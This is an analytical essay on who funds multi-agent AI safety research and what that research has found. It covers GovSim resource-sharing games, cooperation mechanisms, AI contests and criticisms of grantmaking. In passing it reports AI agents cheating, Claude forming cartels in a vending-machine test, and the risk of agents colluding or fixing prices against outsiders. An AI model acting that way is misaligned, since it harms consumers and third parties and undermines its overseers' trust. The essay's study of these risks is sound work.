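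The largest known contract is for an "Arena", a physical space in the UK where agents will run small businesses, operate machines and sell real products. The contract is worth up to £10 million over up to three years, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The best teams will win prizes from a pool of several million pounds. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It first planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, but its programme page, *Scaling Trust*, gives an opening date of early 2027.

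ARIA plans to score agents on whether they complete their tasks and respect their owners' security policies while hostile teams try to make them break those policies. This is a good test of whether an agent can protect its user, but it could miss harm to everyone else. For example, two agents that fix prices might complete their tasks without leaking any secrets.

ARIA also funds open-source tools and fundamental research, including three planned research centres. It has already chosen some teams and now accepts applications at any time. Innovate UK Business Connect lists funding of £100,000 to £3 million per team for projects of 3 to 18 months. Companies can apply to ARIA directly, whereas only nonprofit institutions can lead a project under the joint call. Before the main programme, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* discovery projects included one by Martin Kleppmann at Cambridge on cryptographically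 verifiable supply chain data.

Schmidt Sciences has much less of a public record in this area, and the partners do not mention any earlier multi-agent grants it made. Schmidt Futures, an older initiative by the same founders, did support Christian Schroeder de Witt.

### An AI developer among the funders

Google DeepMind contributes money and technical knowledge, and it can see problems in its own products before outsiders do. It can also apply findings from the funded research quickly if they interest it. It says a diverse community of independent researchers is essential to making safety standards transparent and robust. But its involvement is a conflict of interest, because it is helping to choose research that could show that Google's products are unsafe or need expensive changes.

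Two of the partners' choices happen to suit Google. One is their preference for strengthening existing protocols over replacing them. Google developed one such protocol, A2A, though it later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. The partners' argument for this preference is good regardless of who makes it, and researchers who test A2A may find flaws that embarrass Google.

The partners' other choice, to exclude technical work on inequality in who can deploy powerful agents, is harder to defend. They call this work a distinct agenda, but Tomašev and colleagues recommend measures to prevent any owner or group of agents from gaining too much power and computing capacity, and ARIA warns about platforms that can see everything their users do. Google would be an obvious subject for such research. Every call has to limit its scope, and nothing public suggests that Google asked for the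 exclusion, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

Each of the three papers behind the call comes from one of the partners, and they are not independent opinions. ARIA took its pollution example from Séb Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, and thanks Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation for his contributions.

The partners have published few safeguards against funder influence. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, which puts some distance between Google and the applicants, although Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Researchers keep the rights to their inventions unless their grant agreement specifies otherwise, but the partner funding a project can add its own conditions. The partners have not published the reviewers' names or any rules on when Google's staff must stay out of a decision. They also do not promise that researchers can publish results a funder dislikes.

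Written rules would be useful partly because a company's priorities can change. In August 2026, the month applications closed, Demis Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and handed its leadership to Koray Kavukcuoglu. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that the change raised questions about whether the lab would focus more on commercial work.

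In its own programme, ARIA argues that no single AI lab could run the Arena as a neutral testing ground, and it plans to have a board drawn from universities, industry and civil society decide on changes to the rules. The partners in the joint call could do something similar with little effort by saying, when they announce the winners, who paid for each project, who reviewed it and whether anyone from Google recused themselves.

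## What the funded research has found

The joint call has not produced any research yet, so the best evidence about results comes from earlier grants, mostly from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Much of the research funded by these grants measures how well AI agents cooperate, and some tests ways to make them cooperate more. The better papers are careful and have taught researchers something. There is much less evidence that the work depended on the grants or that anyone outside research has used it.

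### Five agents and a lake

Max Kleiman-Weiner's grant funds research on how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, introduced GovSim, a game that tests whether language models can share a resource without destroying it.

In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Otherwise, the game ends after 12 months.

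The group can catch 50 tons every month, because the other 50 grow back to 100. If four agents each take a fair share of 10 tons but the fifth takes 20, only 40 tons are left, and they grow to 80. To refill the lake, the agents must again leave 50 tons in it, so next month they can catch only 30 tons, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, each of the others catches 16, and the group loses 10 tons in total. If all five agents each take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each ends up with 20 tons for the year instead of 120.

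That is roughly what happened with most models. Piatti and colleagues gave full results for thirteen, and with seven of these the resource lasted little more than a month, with an average catch of about 20 tons per agent. The researchers ran each model 15 times, five times each with the lake, a pasture and a polluted river. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of the 15 runs, which is the source of the 54% figure in the 2025 report. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. With so few runs, GPT-4o's true rate could be between about 30% and 75%, so the order of the top three means little. When the researchers started with four GPT-4o agents and added a selfish newcomer after three months, successful runs fell from 8 to 5.

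The failures seem to come from poor foresight as much as from greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, without a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the fish stock for longer. Agents that could not communicate overused the resource by about 22% more than those that could.

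The researchers also told the agents how much each could take before the stock would shrink, which lengthened survival by four months on average. They call this hint "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same. But the hint also spares the agents the arithmetic, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study that uses the same game, leaves the hint out because the hint gives agents the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce.

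### What newer models do with the lake

If models overfish because they are bad at planning, companies will probably fix the problem as they make models smarter, so a charity does not need to pay for a fix. Newer results partly support this. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harder version of the game. Each agent needs 7 tons a month to live on, and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short.

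With the usual 100-ton lake, the fishery lasted all 12 months with at least one agent left in 72.5% of 40 runs. In 52.5% of runs, the fishery lasted and no agent starved. The thirteen models from 2024 had sustained the resource in 13% of runs on average. The improvement is large, although the rules differ too much for an exact comparison. Several of Rehm's models were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions.

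Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%. This is weak evidence for self-government, because Rehm made six such comparisons, and after he corrected for this the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.21).

The agents did much worse when the lake gradually shrank until it could no longer feed all five of them. Without laws, somebody starved or the fishery collapsed in every run, and with laws the agents avoided this in only one run out of 40. They often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could live, but then voted the proposal down. More time to reason raised the success rate to 27.5%, and every success involved removing somebody. So newer models are much better at a problem that everybody can solve by showing restraint, but they still do badly when somebody has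 to lose, which is closer to what the field means by conflict.

The wording of a vote also had a large effect. In a controlled test, agents passed an expulsion law 8% of the time when they saw the victim's name beforehand, and 55% of the time when the ballot named nobody and the same expulsion would happen later. One sentence of framing could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Results from a single set of prompts may therefore not reliably predict how deployed agents will behave.

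### Rules that make selfish agents cooperate

In Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon, Tewolde and colleagues asked which rules would give purely self-interested agents a reason to cooperate. They tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

With no extra rules, the newer models nearly always defected, meaning they chose the selfish action. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the right way to do that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The result may therefore show that newer models are better at following the instruction, and it is little evidence of how they would behave with an ordinary request from a user.

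One of the rules the researchers tested is a mediator, a trusted program to which players can hand over their decision. Suppose Ana's and Ben's restaurant assistants can let a mediator book for them. Its announced rule is to book one table for each user if both assistants use it, but to hoard tables for its only client if just one does. If Ben's assistant uses the mediator, Ana gets 3 if hers does too and at most 1 if it doesn't. If Ben's assistant doesn't use the mediator, the mediator hoards for Ana, which is the best she could have done anyway. Using the mediator is therefore never worse for Ana, and the same is true for Ben, so two selfish assistants can both use it and get their users 3 each.

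The other three rules were contracts, repeated play with the same partner, and reputation. Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. Under reputation, partners change but each can see the other's record. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everybody defected and 100% that everybody cooperated. The last column shows the calculated result if users kept switching to the models that earned more.

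| Rule | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with a full record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with a short record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, mediators, contracts and reputation with a full record can all support full cooperation among rational players. The differences between these mechanisms in the experiment therefore come from how the models play. Reputation did worst, and the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. This result is relevant to the funders of the joint call, who want research on reputation systems for agents and suspect that human ones will not transfer easily.

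The last column is the most encouraging. Competition usually drives out agents that are nice to everybody, but under these rules it favours agents that cooperate. The proof does not rule out bad outcomes, because everybody defecting is also stable. The experiments also assume that the mediator is honest and that nobody can escape a contract, and meeting those conditions is most of the difficulty in real life. The researchers warn that the same rules could help agents collude against outsiders.

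A model from outside these projects also shows how much enforcement matters. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards for a whole group. A small version played a public-goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. During training, its contributions peaked at 81% of what it had, fell to 31% fifty steps later, and recovered only to about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. Group rewards alone were apparently not enough to keep the model cooperative.

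### Two contests

The foundation has also paid for contests in which researchers build agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar agents. The first, in 2023, used Melting Pot's simple game worlds. Testing with unfamiliar agents matters because, as *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains, agents that train together can become so used to one another that they seem to have learned to cooperate, but then fail with unfamiliar ones.

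The Cooperative AI Foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 teams took part, probably because it includes only those that reached the final evaluation. The paper reanalyses the results on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen, using labels for the social skills each scenario required to estimate how good each entry was at each skill.

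Tešić and colleagues found that the top entries were especially likely to score well where no cooperative skill was needed, while some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. The organisers had also reported that the winner used hard-coded rules for specific game worlds, so at least part of the prize money went to a solution that the contest was meant to discourage. The estimates depend on labels that Tešić and colleagues say need improvement. Two of the organisers, Joel Leibo and Rakshit Trivedi, helped to write the paper, and the organisers deserve credit for this criticism of their own scoring.

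The 2024 contest used Concordia, in which language models act out stories. In one, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages go up, but each worker earns more that day by going to work. In another, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Contestants wrote code to guide a model's decisions, and all had to use Google's small Gemma 2 model, so nobody could win by paying for a better one.

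*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of test. In some scenarios, most of the characters were copies of the contestant's agent, while in others, most were characters the organisers had designed. An agent that can cooperate only with its own copies would do well in the first kind and badly in the second.

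The 197 participants made 878 submissions, though only 25 teams entered agents for evaluation. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

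Smith and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the contest measures cooperation. But these scenarios may also have been more complicated than a small model could handle, since Gemma sometimes produced text unrelated to the situation. Several contestants said their agents had scored much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their code to those scenarios. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because they describe one small model from 2024. The scenarios and the method should be more useful if someone runs them on current models.

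### Projects with less to judge

The foundation's lists give more detail about the plans of three other projects than about their findings. In one of these, Wolfram Barfuss studies when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to. He applies methods from complex systems research to public-goods games with many players, which resemble the problem of cutting carbon emissions. As of December 2024, his paper *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* was due to appear in the journal *PNAS*.

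Michael Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty want to measure an agent's cooperativeness by the outcomes it produces. Their measures would credit an agent for skill in finding deals that make everybody better off. An agent that gives away everything it has may create little value, even if it is well-intentioned. The foundation listed no outputs from this project in December 2024, but the grant had begun only that year.

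Mia Taylor's project studies where goals such as spite come from. It examines whether a model trained on more examples of spiteful behaviour is more likely to become spiteful when developers later train it with rewards. If so, developers could change the data before the problem arises. The foundation listed no results from the project in July 2025, and Taylor left the Center on Long-Term Risk the following month.

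### Would it have happened anyway?

Kleiman-Weiner's grant from the foundation probably did more to extend GovSim than to create it. The GovSim researchers thank the foundation, but the first version of their paper appeared in April 2024, the year the grant began, and the foundation had already named GovSim in its grant description as an example of what he would develop. Piatti and colleagues also thank the German research ministry, the American and Swiss national science foundations and the Hasler Foundation. One lead author, Zhijing Jin, had doctoral fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, so these two funders supported multi-agent research without having a programme for it.

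The contests probably depended more on the foundation. Melting Pot existed before the grant and Google DeepMind co-sponsored the Concordia contest, so the software and some of the money would have been available anyway. But somebody had to organise the contests and write new scenarios. Chandler Smith and Lewis Hammond of the foundation co-wrote the Concordia paper, which makes the foundation's contribution easier to see but also means that the funder helped write the account of its own contest.

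The case for counterfactual impact is probably strongest for the Carnegie Mellon lab, because Macroscopic Ventures supplied the money to set it up, some of it through the foundation. But Conitzer had co-written two papers on "disarmament games" in 2017 and 2018, well before the grants, and would surely have kept working on game theory without them. The grants may have mattered more for his students and their collaborators. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which he and Tewolde worked on, examines whether models cooperate more when they learn that they are similar. Its acknowledgments mention two holders of the foundation's doctoral fellowships and two people from its summer fellowship. One of the summer fellows, Akash Kundu, is also listed among the notable contributors to the Concordia contest. The foundation hopes to create this kind of path into the field, although people who enter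 such a contest are already interested in the subject.

The foundation's own evidence is mostly about how participants felt, such as the 74% at its 2024 summer school who said they were more motivated to work in the field. Tilli also reports that most participants in a retreat for senior researchers said it had started new collaborations and helped them clarify their priorities. These are good signs for the events, but they do not show what people would have done otherwise. If 30 of the 46 summer school students went on to work in the field, but 27 of them would have done so anyway, the school would have added only three researchers. A survey of students also cannot show whether anybody uses the research.

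The foundation could learn more about the effect of its doctoral fellowship by tracking the nearly 30 students it turned down in the first round even though staff had rated their applications highly. If most of them are working on cooperative AI in a few years, the fellowship has probably changed little. The comparison would be imperfect, since staff presumably chose the strongest applicants, but it would be much better evidence than asking fellows whether the fellowship helped them.

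### Who uses the results?

Other researchers use GovSim. *A Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) revisits the original experiments. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the game to study how relationships between agents affect their cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) builds on the game by giving one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. Rehm works at Meta, so at least one person at an AI developer knows the game, but an employee's research paper is not evidence that Meta uses it to decide whether a model is safe.

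There is little public evidence that developers use any of these tests in that way. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues looked through the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboards and found only two that concerned multi-agent systems: a set of questions about finance and Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Neither came from the projects described here. Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in developers' system cards. Companies may run such tests privately, and CoopEval is too new for its absence to mean much.

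Regulators have listened to the arguments of the foundation's staff more than to the research it has funded. The staff's proposals for the European Union's Code of Practice concerned multi-agent risks in general, and there is no sign that they relied on the results of a particular grant. The foundation also worked on multi-agent tests for the UK AI Security Institute when the institute was new. If the institute still uses them, that would be better evidence of practical value than anything in the published papers.

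Developers sometimes act on the results of multi-agent tests, as Anthropic did after Claude formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, the competitive version of the vending-machine test. A company that sells agents to businesses has much more reason to care how those agents run a business than how they manage a simulated lake. The joint call's emphasis on realistic tools and budgets may therefore do more than better game theory would to get funded tests into use.

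## Criticisms of how the money is divided

There is so little evidence that anyone outside research uses the results that a donor might reasonably ask whether the money is well spent. Some AI safety researchers think work on interactions gets too little money, while others think it can wait until single systems are safe. The funders' own records suggest that good projects were scarcer than money, that a few people appear too often among funders and grantees, and that some grants went to the wrong multi-agent problems.

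### Too little for interactions

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they help to prevent catastrophes comparable to human extinction, and for how neglected they were. About half his reason for writing was a worry that aligning one system with one person would not be enough. The table shows six of the ten areas.

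| Research area | Who is involved | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for AI | Many people, many systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | One person, one system | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Many people, one system | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | One system | 3 | 8 | 7 |
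| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Many systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (teaching a system what people want) | One person, one system | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch calls his scores entirely subjective, and they do not consistently favor multi-agent work. He gives multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 for helpfulness because he thinks companies will mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast machines, which could learn to cooperate with each other and leave people out. He gives interpretability 8, although it concerns a single system, partly because institutions that rely on AI can cooperate more easily if they understand each other's systems. A funder who followed these scores would spend more on research into how groups of people can govern multiple AI systems, but would not simply move money from single-agent to multi-agent research.

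In 2021 Critch developed the argument into a warning that people could gradually lose their influence. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes, such as competition between companies, that continue in much the same way whoever carries out each step. If a company refuses to replace its slow human managers with software, a rival can do so and take its customers. In one of Critch's stories, automated businesses become so productive that they give people free houses and cars, and hardly anybody objects. By the time people realise that the businesses no longer serve them, they can't stop the businesses from using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch complains that hardly any technical researchers both worry about such catastrophes and study group behaviour.

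Until 2026, the spending record mostly supported his view. On the narrow estimate given earlier, three large funders put about 4% of the money examined into multi-agent work, and nearly all of that came from Macroscopic Ventures. Google DeepMind says it spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. The joint call and ARIA's programme have since made the area much less neglected, although much of ARIA's money will go to making agents more useful.

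But a small share of the money is not necessarily too small. Critch scores helpfulness and neglect but gives no separate score for tractability, so a donor cannot use his table to estimate what the next $1 million would achieve. He also expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to stop being neglected by 2030 without any help from philanthropists. However, that forecast is about the whole field, which could become popular and still contain very little safety work. He doubted that the field would become more civic-minded as it grew.

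### Could aligned AI solve the problem later?

Several AI safety researchers found Critch's stories unconvincing because the machines in them do not seem aligned with their owners. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would warn them that the oxygen was running out, and would work as hard to secure food as to build factories. If researchers can build systems this well aligned, people can ask them how to cooperate. Grants for bargaining research today would then fund work that these systems will soon do faster and better. If AI advisers honestly told the leaders of the most powerful countries that competition was about to kill everyone, those few governments could force companies to slow down.

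The argument has some support within the multi-agent field. DiGiovanni expects very advanced systems to find safe Pareto improvements on their own, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as systems improve. The incidents of summer 2026 also suggest that badly aligned single systems are the more immediate danger, since OpenAI's agents were probably trying to cheat before they joined the swarm. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving divided its attention much as this argument recommends, though it did not give the argument as its reason.

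Much of the disagreement is about how much it costs a company to keep serving people while it competes. Suppose that most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on keeping people safe and fed. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the others have grown 10,000 times, this company will have grown

$$10{,}000^{0.95/0.99} \approx 6{,}900 \text{ times}.$$

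The faithful system will be about 69% as large as a rival that started at the same size. Alignment solves most of the problem in this case, because the system can remain faithful without falling disastrously behind. But if it waits for human approval of important decisions, and this halves its growth rate, it will have grown only 100-fold and be 1% as large as its rival. Its owners may then tell it to stop asking for approval, even if they all wish that nobody had to.

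Alignment is also a matter of degree. Critch calculates that to be even 55% sure that a million AI operations will all avoid some disaster, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each. This assumes that the risks are independent and that a single failure is enough to cause the disaster, but in practice people catch many mistakes before they do much harm. The calculation also supports making each system more reliable as much as it supports studying interactions, so it doesn't settle which should come first.

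A better reply to the argument for waiting is that some mistakes may be impossible to undo. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each set up a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everybody. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the danger also comes from the two countries' decision to deter threats with threats. Nobody could later ask a wiser AI system to repair the damage. Damage from the commitment races that the Center on Long-Term Risk studies couldn't be repaired later either.

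Leaders might give such power to a system that was bad at predicting wars if it had impressed them at other tasks and they feared that a rival would move first. One objection is that they would have to be very foolish to do so, and that a competent system would warn them of the risk. It is some comfort that the great powers have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union did build Dead Hand.

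Critch says it would be "a terrible idea" to leave questions about combining many people's values to future AI systems, because people who had never studied the questions would find it hard to tell whether the answers were reasonable. He also argues that progress on alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties. This second argument seems less persuasive now, because companies have released powerful agents quickly even though the agents' alignment is plainly imperfect.

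The argument for waiting is therefore stronger against some projects than others. Research on how two friendly agents can divide a task more efficiently can wait, and companies will probably pay for it anyway. Research on automatic retaliation, or on protocols that will be hard to replace once everybody uses them, may be worth much less in ten years. A funder who largely accepts "alignment first" could still support this second kind of work, but neither side has estimated how much money it should get.

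### A budget the foundation could not spend

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported that in 2024 it funded three of about 350 applications and used less than half of its grant budget. The criticism that the field does not need more money is inferred from this report. The foundation may have made so few grants because there were too few suitable researchers, its call was unclear, or its standards were too high.

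The unclear call explains many of the rejections, since most proposals did not fit what the foundation wanted. If 80% were out of scope and half of the remaining 70 did not match its priorities, there would be 35 serious candidates. The foundation funded three and asked two more for revisions, so it would have accepted about 9% of the serious candidates, or 14% if both revised proposals were funded. Either rate would be normal for a competitive research grant, so the very low overall success rate is poor evidence that the foundation's standards were unreasonable.

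The proposals that the foundation nearly funded are better evidence. It saw promising ideas in many more applications than it accepted. A less demanding funder might have funded more of them, and one with more staff might have helped applicants improve their proposals, which would have increased the number of grants without lowering its standards.

The foundation was so short of staff that it had to bring in contractors to review applications. Yet it planned to improve the programme in 2025 by changing its priorities, "not by adding resources". This is hard to understand, given that about £900,000 of the grant budget was left over. That would cover about six years of the top salary, £140,000, that the Cooperative AI Foundation later advertised for its chief executive. People who can judge this research are hard to find, though, and the best of them may prefer to do research themselves.

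The foundation's spending in 2023 offers some evidence of a shortage of researchers. It spent well over its target that year, mostly on established university groups. Having funded many of the obvious candidates, it would naturally find fewer in 2024. The supply of younger people looks better, because the foundation turned away nearly 30 applicants whom staff had rated highly in the first round of its doctoral fellowship. The field may therefore have enough people who want to do the research but too few who can already lead a large project.

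The Cooperative AI Foundation made more grants in 2025, after clarifying its call, which fits the view that the previous call was the problem. But it had also added an early-career track and earlier feedback, so it is unclear which change caused the increase.

The funding terms may also have been unattractive. The Cooperative AI Foundation covers overheads, such as buildings and administration, only up to 10% of a project's direct costs, and it does not pay for teaching. Many universities charge outside funders much more than 10%, so a professor with other funding options might have looked elsewhere however clear the call was.

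These explanations have different implications for the joint call's $10 million. If only three in 350 applications were good enough, as in 2024, the partners would need nearly 1,200 applications to fund ten projects at $1 million each, or nearly 3,900 to fund 33 projects at $300,000 each. They are unlikely to receive that many, so they will have to fund a much larger proportion of applications to spend the full amount.

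If the main problem in 2024 was an unclear call, this is quite possible. The partners published a detailed agenda with explicit exclusions, and the Cooperative AI Foundation lists two webinars for applicants, though the second took place only 16 days before the deadline. If the problem was high standards and too little help, this is less likely. The call has one deadline and mentions no preliminary proposals, so applicants may not get the advice that every successful applicant needed in 2024. Schmidt Sciences will also apply the 10% limit on overheads to any projects it funds.

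If there are too few experienced researchers, a large single round will mostly increase the budgets of people who already have grants. The partners could avoid this by keeping some money for a later round, or by choosing teams led by people from cybersecurity or economics who have not worked on AI safety before. Because the total is "up to" $10 million, they can spend less, and probably should if the proposals are weak.

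The best reply to the criticism is that funders can relieve all of these shortages by paying to train researchers, hire reviewers and employ staff to help applicants. But most of this takes years, and the reply is a better argument for funding fellowships and staff than for suddenly increasing large project grants.

### A small circle of people

The concern that too few people control the money is also an inference, mainly from lists of staff, trustees and grants. Jesse Clifton, who used to run the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), is both a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a grantmaking officer at its main donor, Macroscopic Ventures. Michael Wellman received a grant from the CLR Fund in 2021 and shared a second grant, which began in 2024, from the foundation. The two grants total about $598,000.

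Wellman's case looks fairly innocent, and the two funders may simply have noticed the same good researcher. Clifton was not among the fund managers who approved the first grant, and he joined the foundation's board in 2025, after the second project had begun. The projects also differ, since one is about agents that bargain and the other is about how to measure cooperation.

Connections did count in Wellman's favour, though. The managers at the Center on Long-Term Risk inferred that he took the risks of advanced AI seriously from his affiliation with a safety research center at Berkeley, his funding from the Future of Life Institute and his talk at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. They were also reassured that Nisan Stiennon seemed to have strong ties to the AI safety community. Checking whether applicants care about the purpose of a grant is sensible, but an equally good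 economist without these connections would have to show that they cared in some other way.

The CLR Fund's support for former employees of the center is harder to explain as coincidence. Johannes Treutlein, Caspar Oesterheld, Tobias Pulver and Kaj Sotala all worked at the center before receiving grants. Together they got about $360,000, or 22% of all the money the fund has given. Pulver received $65,397 towards a master's degree in Zurich and a survey. Two of the fund's three managers had worked with him, and they justified this conflict of interest in the same words they used for Treutlein's. They gave Sotala a grant instead of a job because his research lay outside the center's priorities.

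The managers can judge former employees' abilities better than other applicants', and several former employees have done good work since. But managers may also overestimate applicants they know well, and they will rarely learn what an unfamiliar applicant could have done with the money.

The funders have rules on conflicts of interest, such as the CLR Fund's ban on grants to the center itself and the foundation's use of external reviewers when its own advisers apply. The foundation does not explain in its guidelines for applicants what happens when an applicant has ties to a trustee or to the main donor. As trustees of a British charity, its board members have a legal duty to manage conflicts of interest, but outsiders can't see how they do so in a particular case. Outsiders could learn more from the reasons the CLR Fund published for its early grants than from either funder's rules, but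 the fund no longer publishes reasons for new grants.

However, a new field is bound to be small. If Critch was right that very few technical researchers understood both catastrophic risks and group behaviour, any competent funder would have kept meeting the same people. In 2020, before the foundation existed, he named three main sources of good work on agent foundations, including the groups around Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke, and Joseph Halpern at Cornell. Both men later received grants from the foundation. This is a rough check on favouritism, because at least one person outside the foundation had already judged their work to be good.

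Even if everyone is honest, funders who share advisers and ideas may make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three funders has a 30% chance of rejecting a certain good proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that all three reject it is less than 3%. If they all rely on one person's opinion, the chance is 30%. More donors will therefore help only if they bring different judgement as well as more money. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA may bring both to the joint call, but all the partners are using one research agenda, which the foundation helped to write.

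### Games, real agents and institutions

Some of the doubts about simple games come from funders. Before the CLR Fund made its 2019 grant for modelling technology races, one evaluator tentatively doubted that simulations with many simple agents could be usefully applied to races between AI developers, and recommended that the team do more to connect its research to real problems. While at the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli also warned against drawing firm conclusions from toy experiments.

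The Cooperative AI Foundation's list from December 2024 largely supports the criticism. None of the twelve summaries includes a plan to measure what AI agents did in a real market or company. Several projects study public-goods games or small learning agents, and even the work on language models mostly uses test environments. It is surprising that none of the projects observed deployed agents, though one would not expect this of those about human judgement or theory.

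One defence is that few such agents existed, so there was little data for a funder to pay for. But the foundation could have supported studies of pricing algorithms in other markets, like the study of German petrol stations. These programs are much simpler than language models, but so are many of the agents in the games the foundation funded.

A more lasting advantage of games is that researchers can run them thousands of times and change one rule at a time. Nobody can restart a real market to test a different rule. Akbir Khan's £10,000 project tested agents in more complex games, and related work rebuilt scenarios from Melting Pot to need less computing power, so more researchers could use them. A study of today's deployed agents may also be out of date within a year, whereas any agent that cares only about its own user will have the same reasons to hoard restaurant tables.

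A funder needs both kinds of evidence, because games can suggest which rules make agents cooperate and field data can show whether the same problems occur outside the laboratory. The 2026 call moves towards realism by asking for long simulations with realistic tools and budgets, but these are still simulations. It would be a pity if a call about agents deployed by many companies funded no research on how those agents behave in practice.

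The other complaint is that funders pay for technical work when the real need is for institutions. The foundation's published grants include about $844,000 (23% of the total) for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which Critch scored 2 for helpfulness, and $233,000 (6%) for Ariel Procaccia's project in computational social choice, a field he scored 7. No grant was mainly about accountability, which he scored 8, and only 1% of the money went to governance.

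The comparison is a little unfair to the foundation. Critch thought the most useful projects in multi-agent reinforcement learning were probably those that get competing, separately trained agents to cooperate, and the foundation mostly chose such projects. He also warned that even these could help machines collude against people. The foundation tries to limit this danger through its policy on dual-use abilities.

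The grant list also leaves out governance work by the Cooperative AI Foundation's own staff. In the summer of 2026, the foundation's blog covered AI for democracy, AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, and thresholds for governing groups of agents. Staff can advise policymakers quickly without a grant, but they cannot replace independent researchers who might disagree with them.

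Neither the foundation's 2025 call nor the joint call accepts advocacy projects. This limit is reasonable for a research programme and still allows research on how institutions work. The mediators and contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested are institutions for machines, and the joint call invites work on identity and reputation systems. The joint call offers less to researchers who want to study courts, regulators or competition law, and they would probably have to find funding elsewhere.

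Critch's account of how research helps also makes the choice between technical work and institutions less stark. He argues that governments rarely require what companies can plausibly call impossible. Suppose a regulator wants every company to be able to prove that its agents have not joined a cartel. Companies can dismiss the demand as unrealistic if a workable method is ten years away, but much less easily if researchers have already published one that nearly works. On this view, the most valuable technical grants are for methods that a future law will need, and funders should ask lawyers and regulators what those are before choosing projects.
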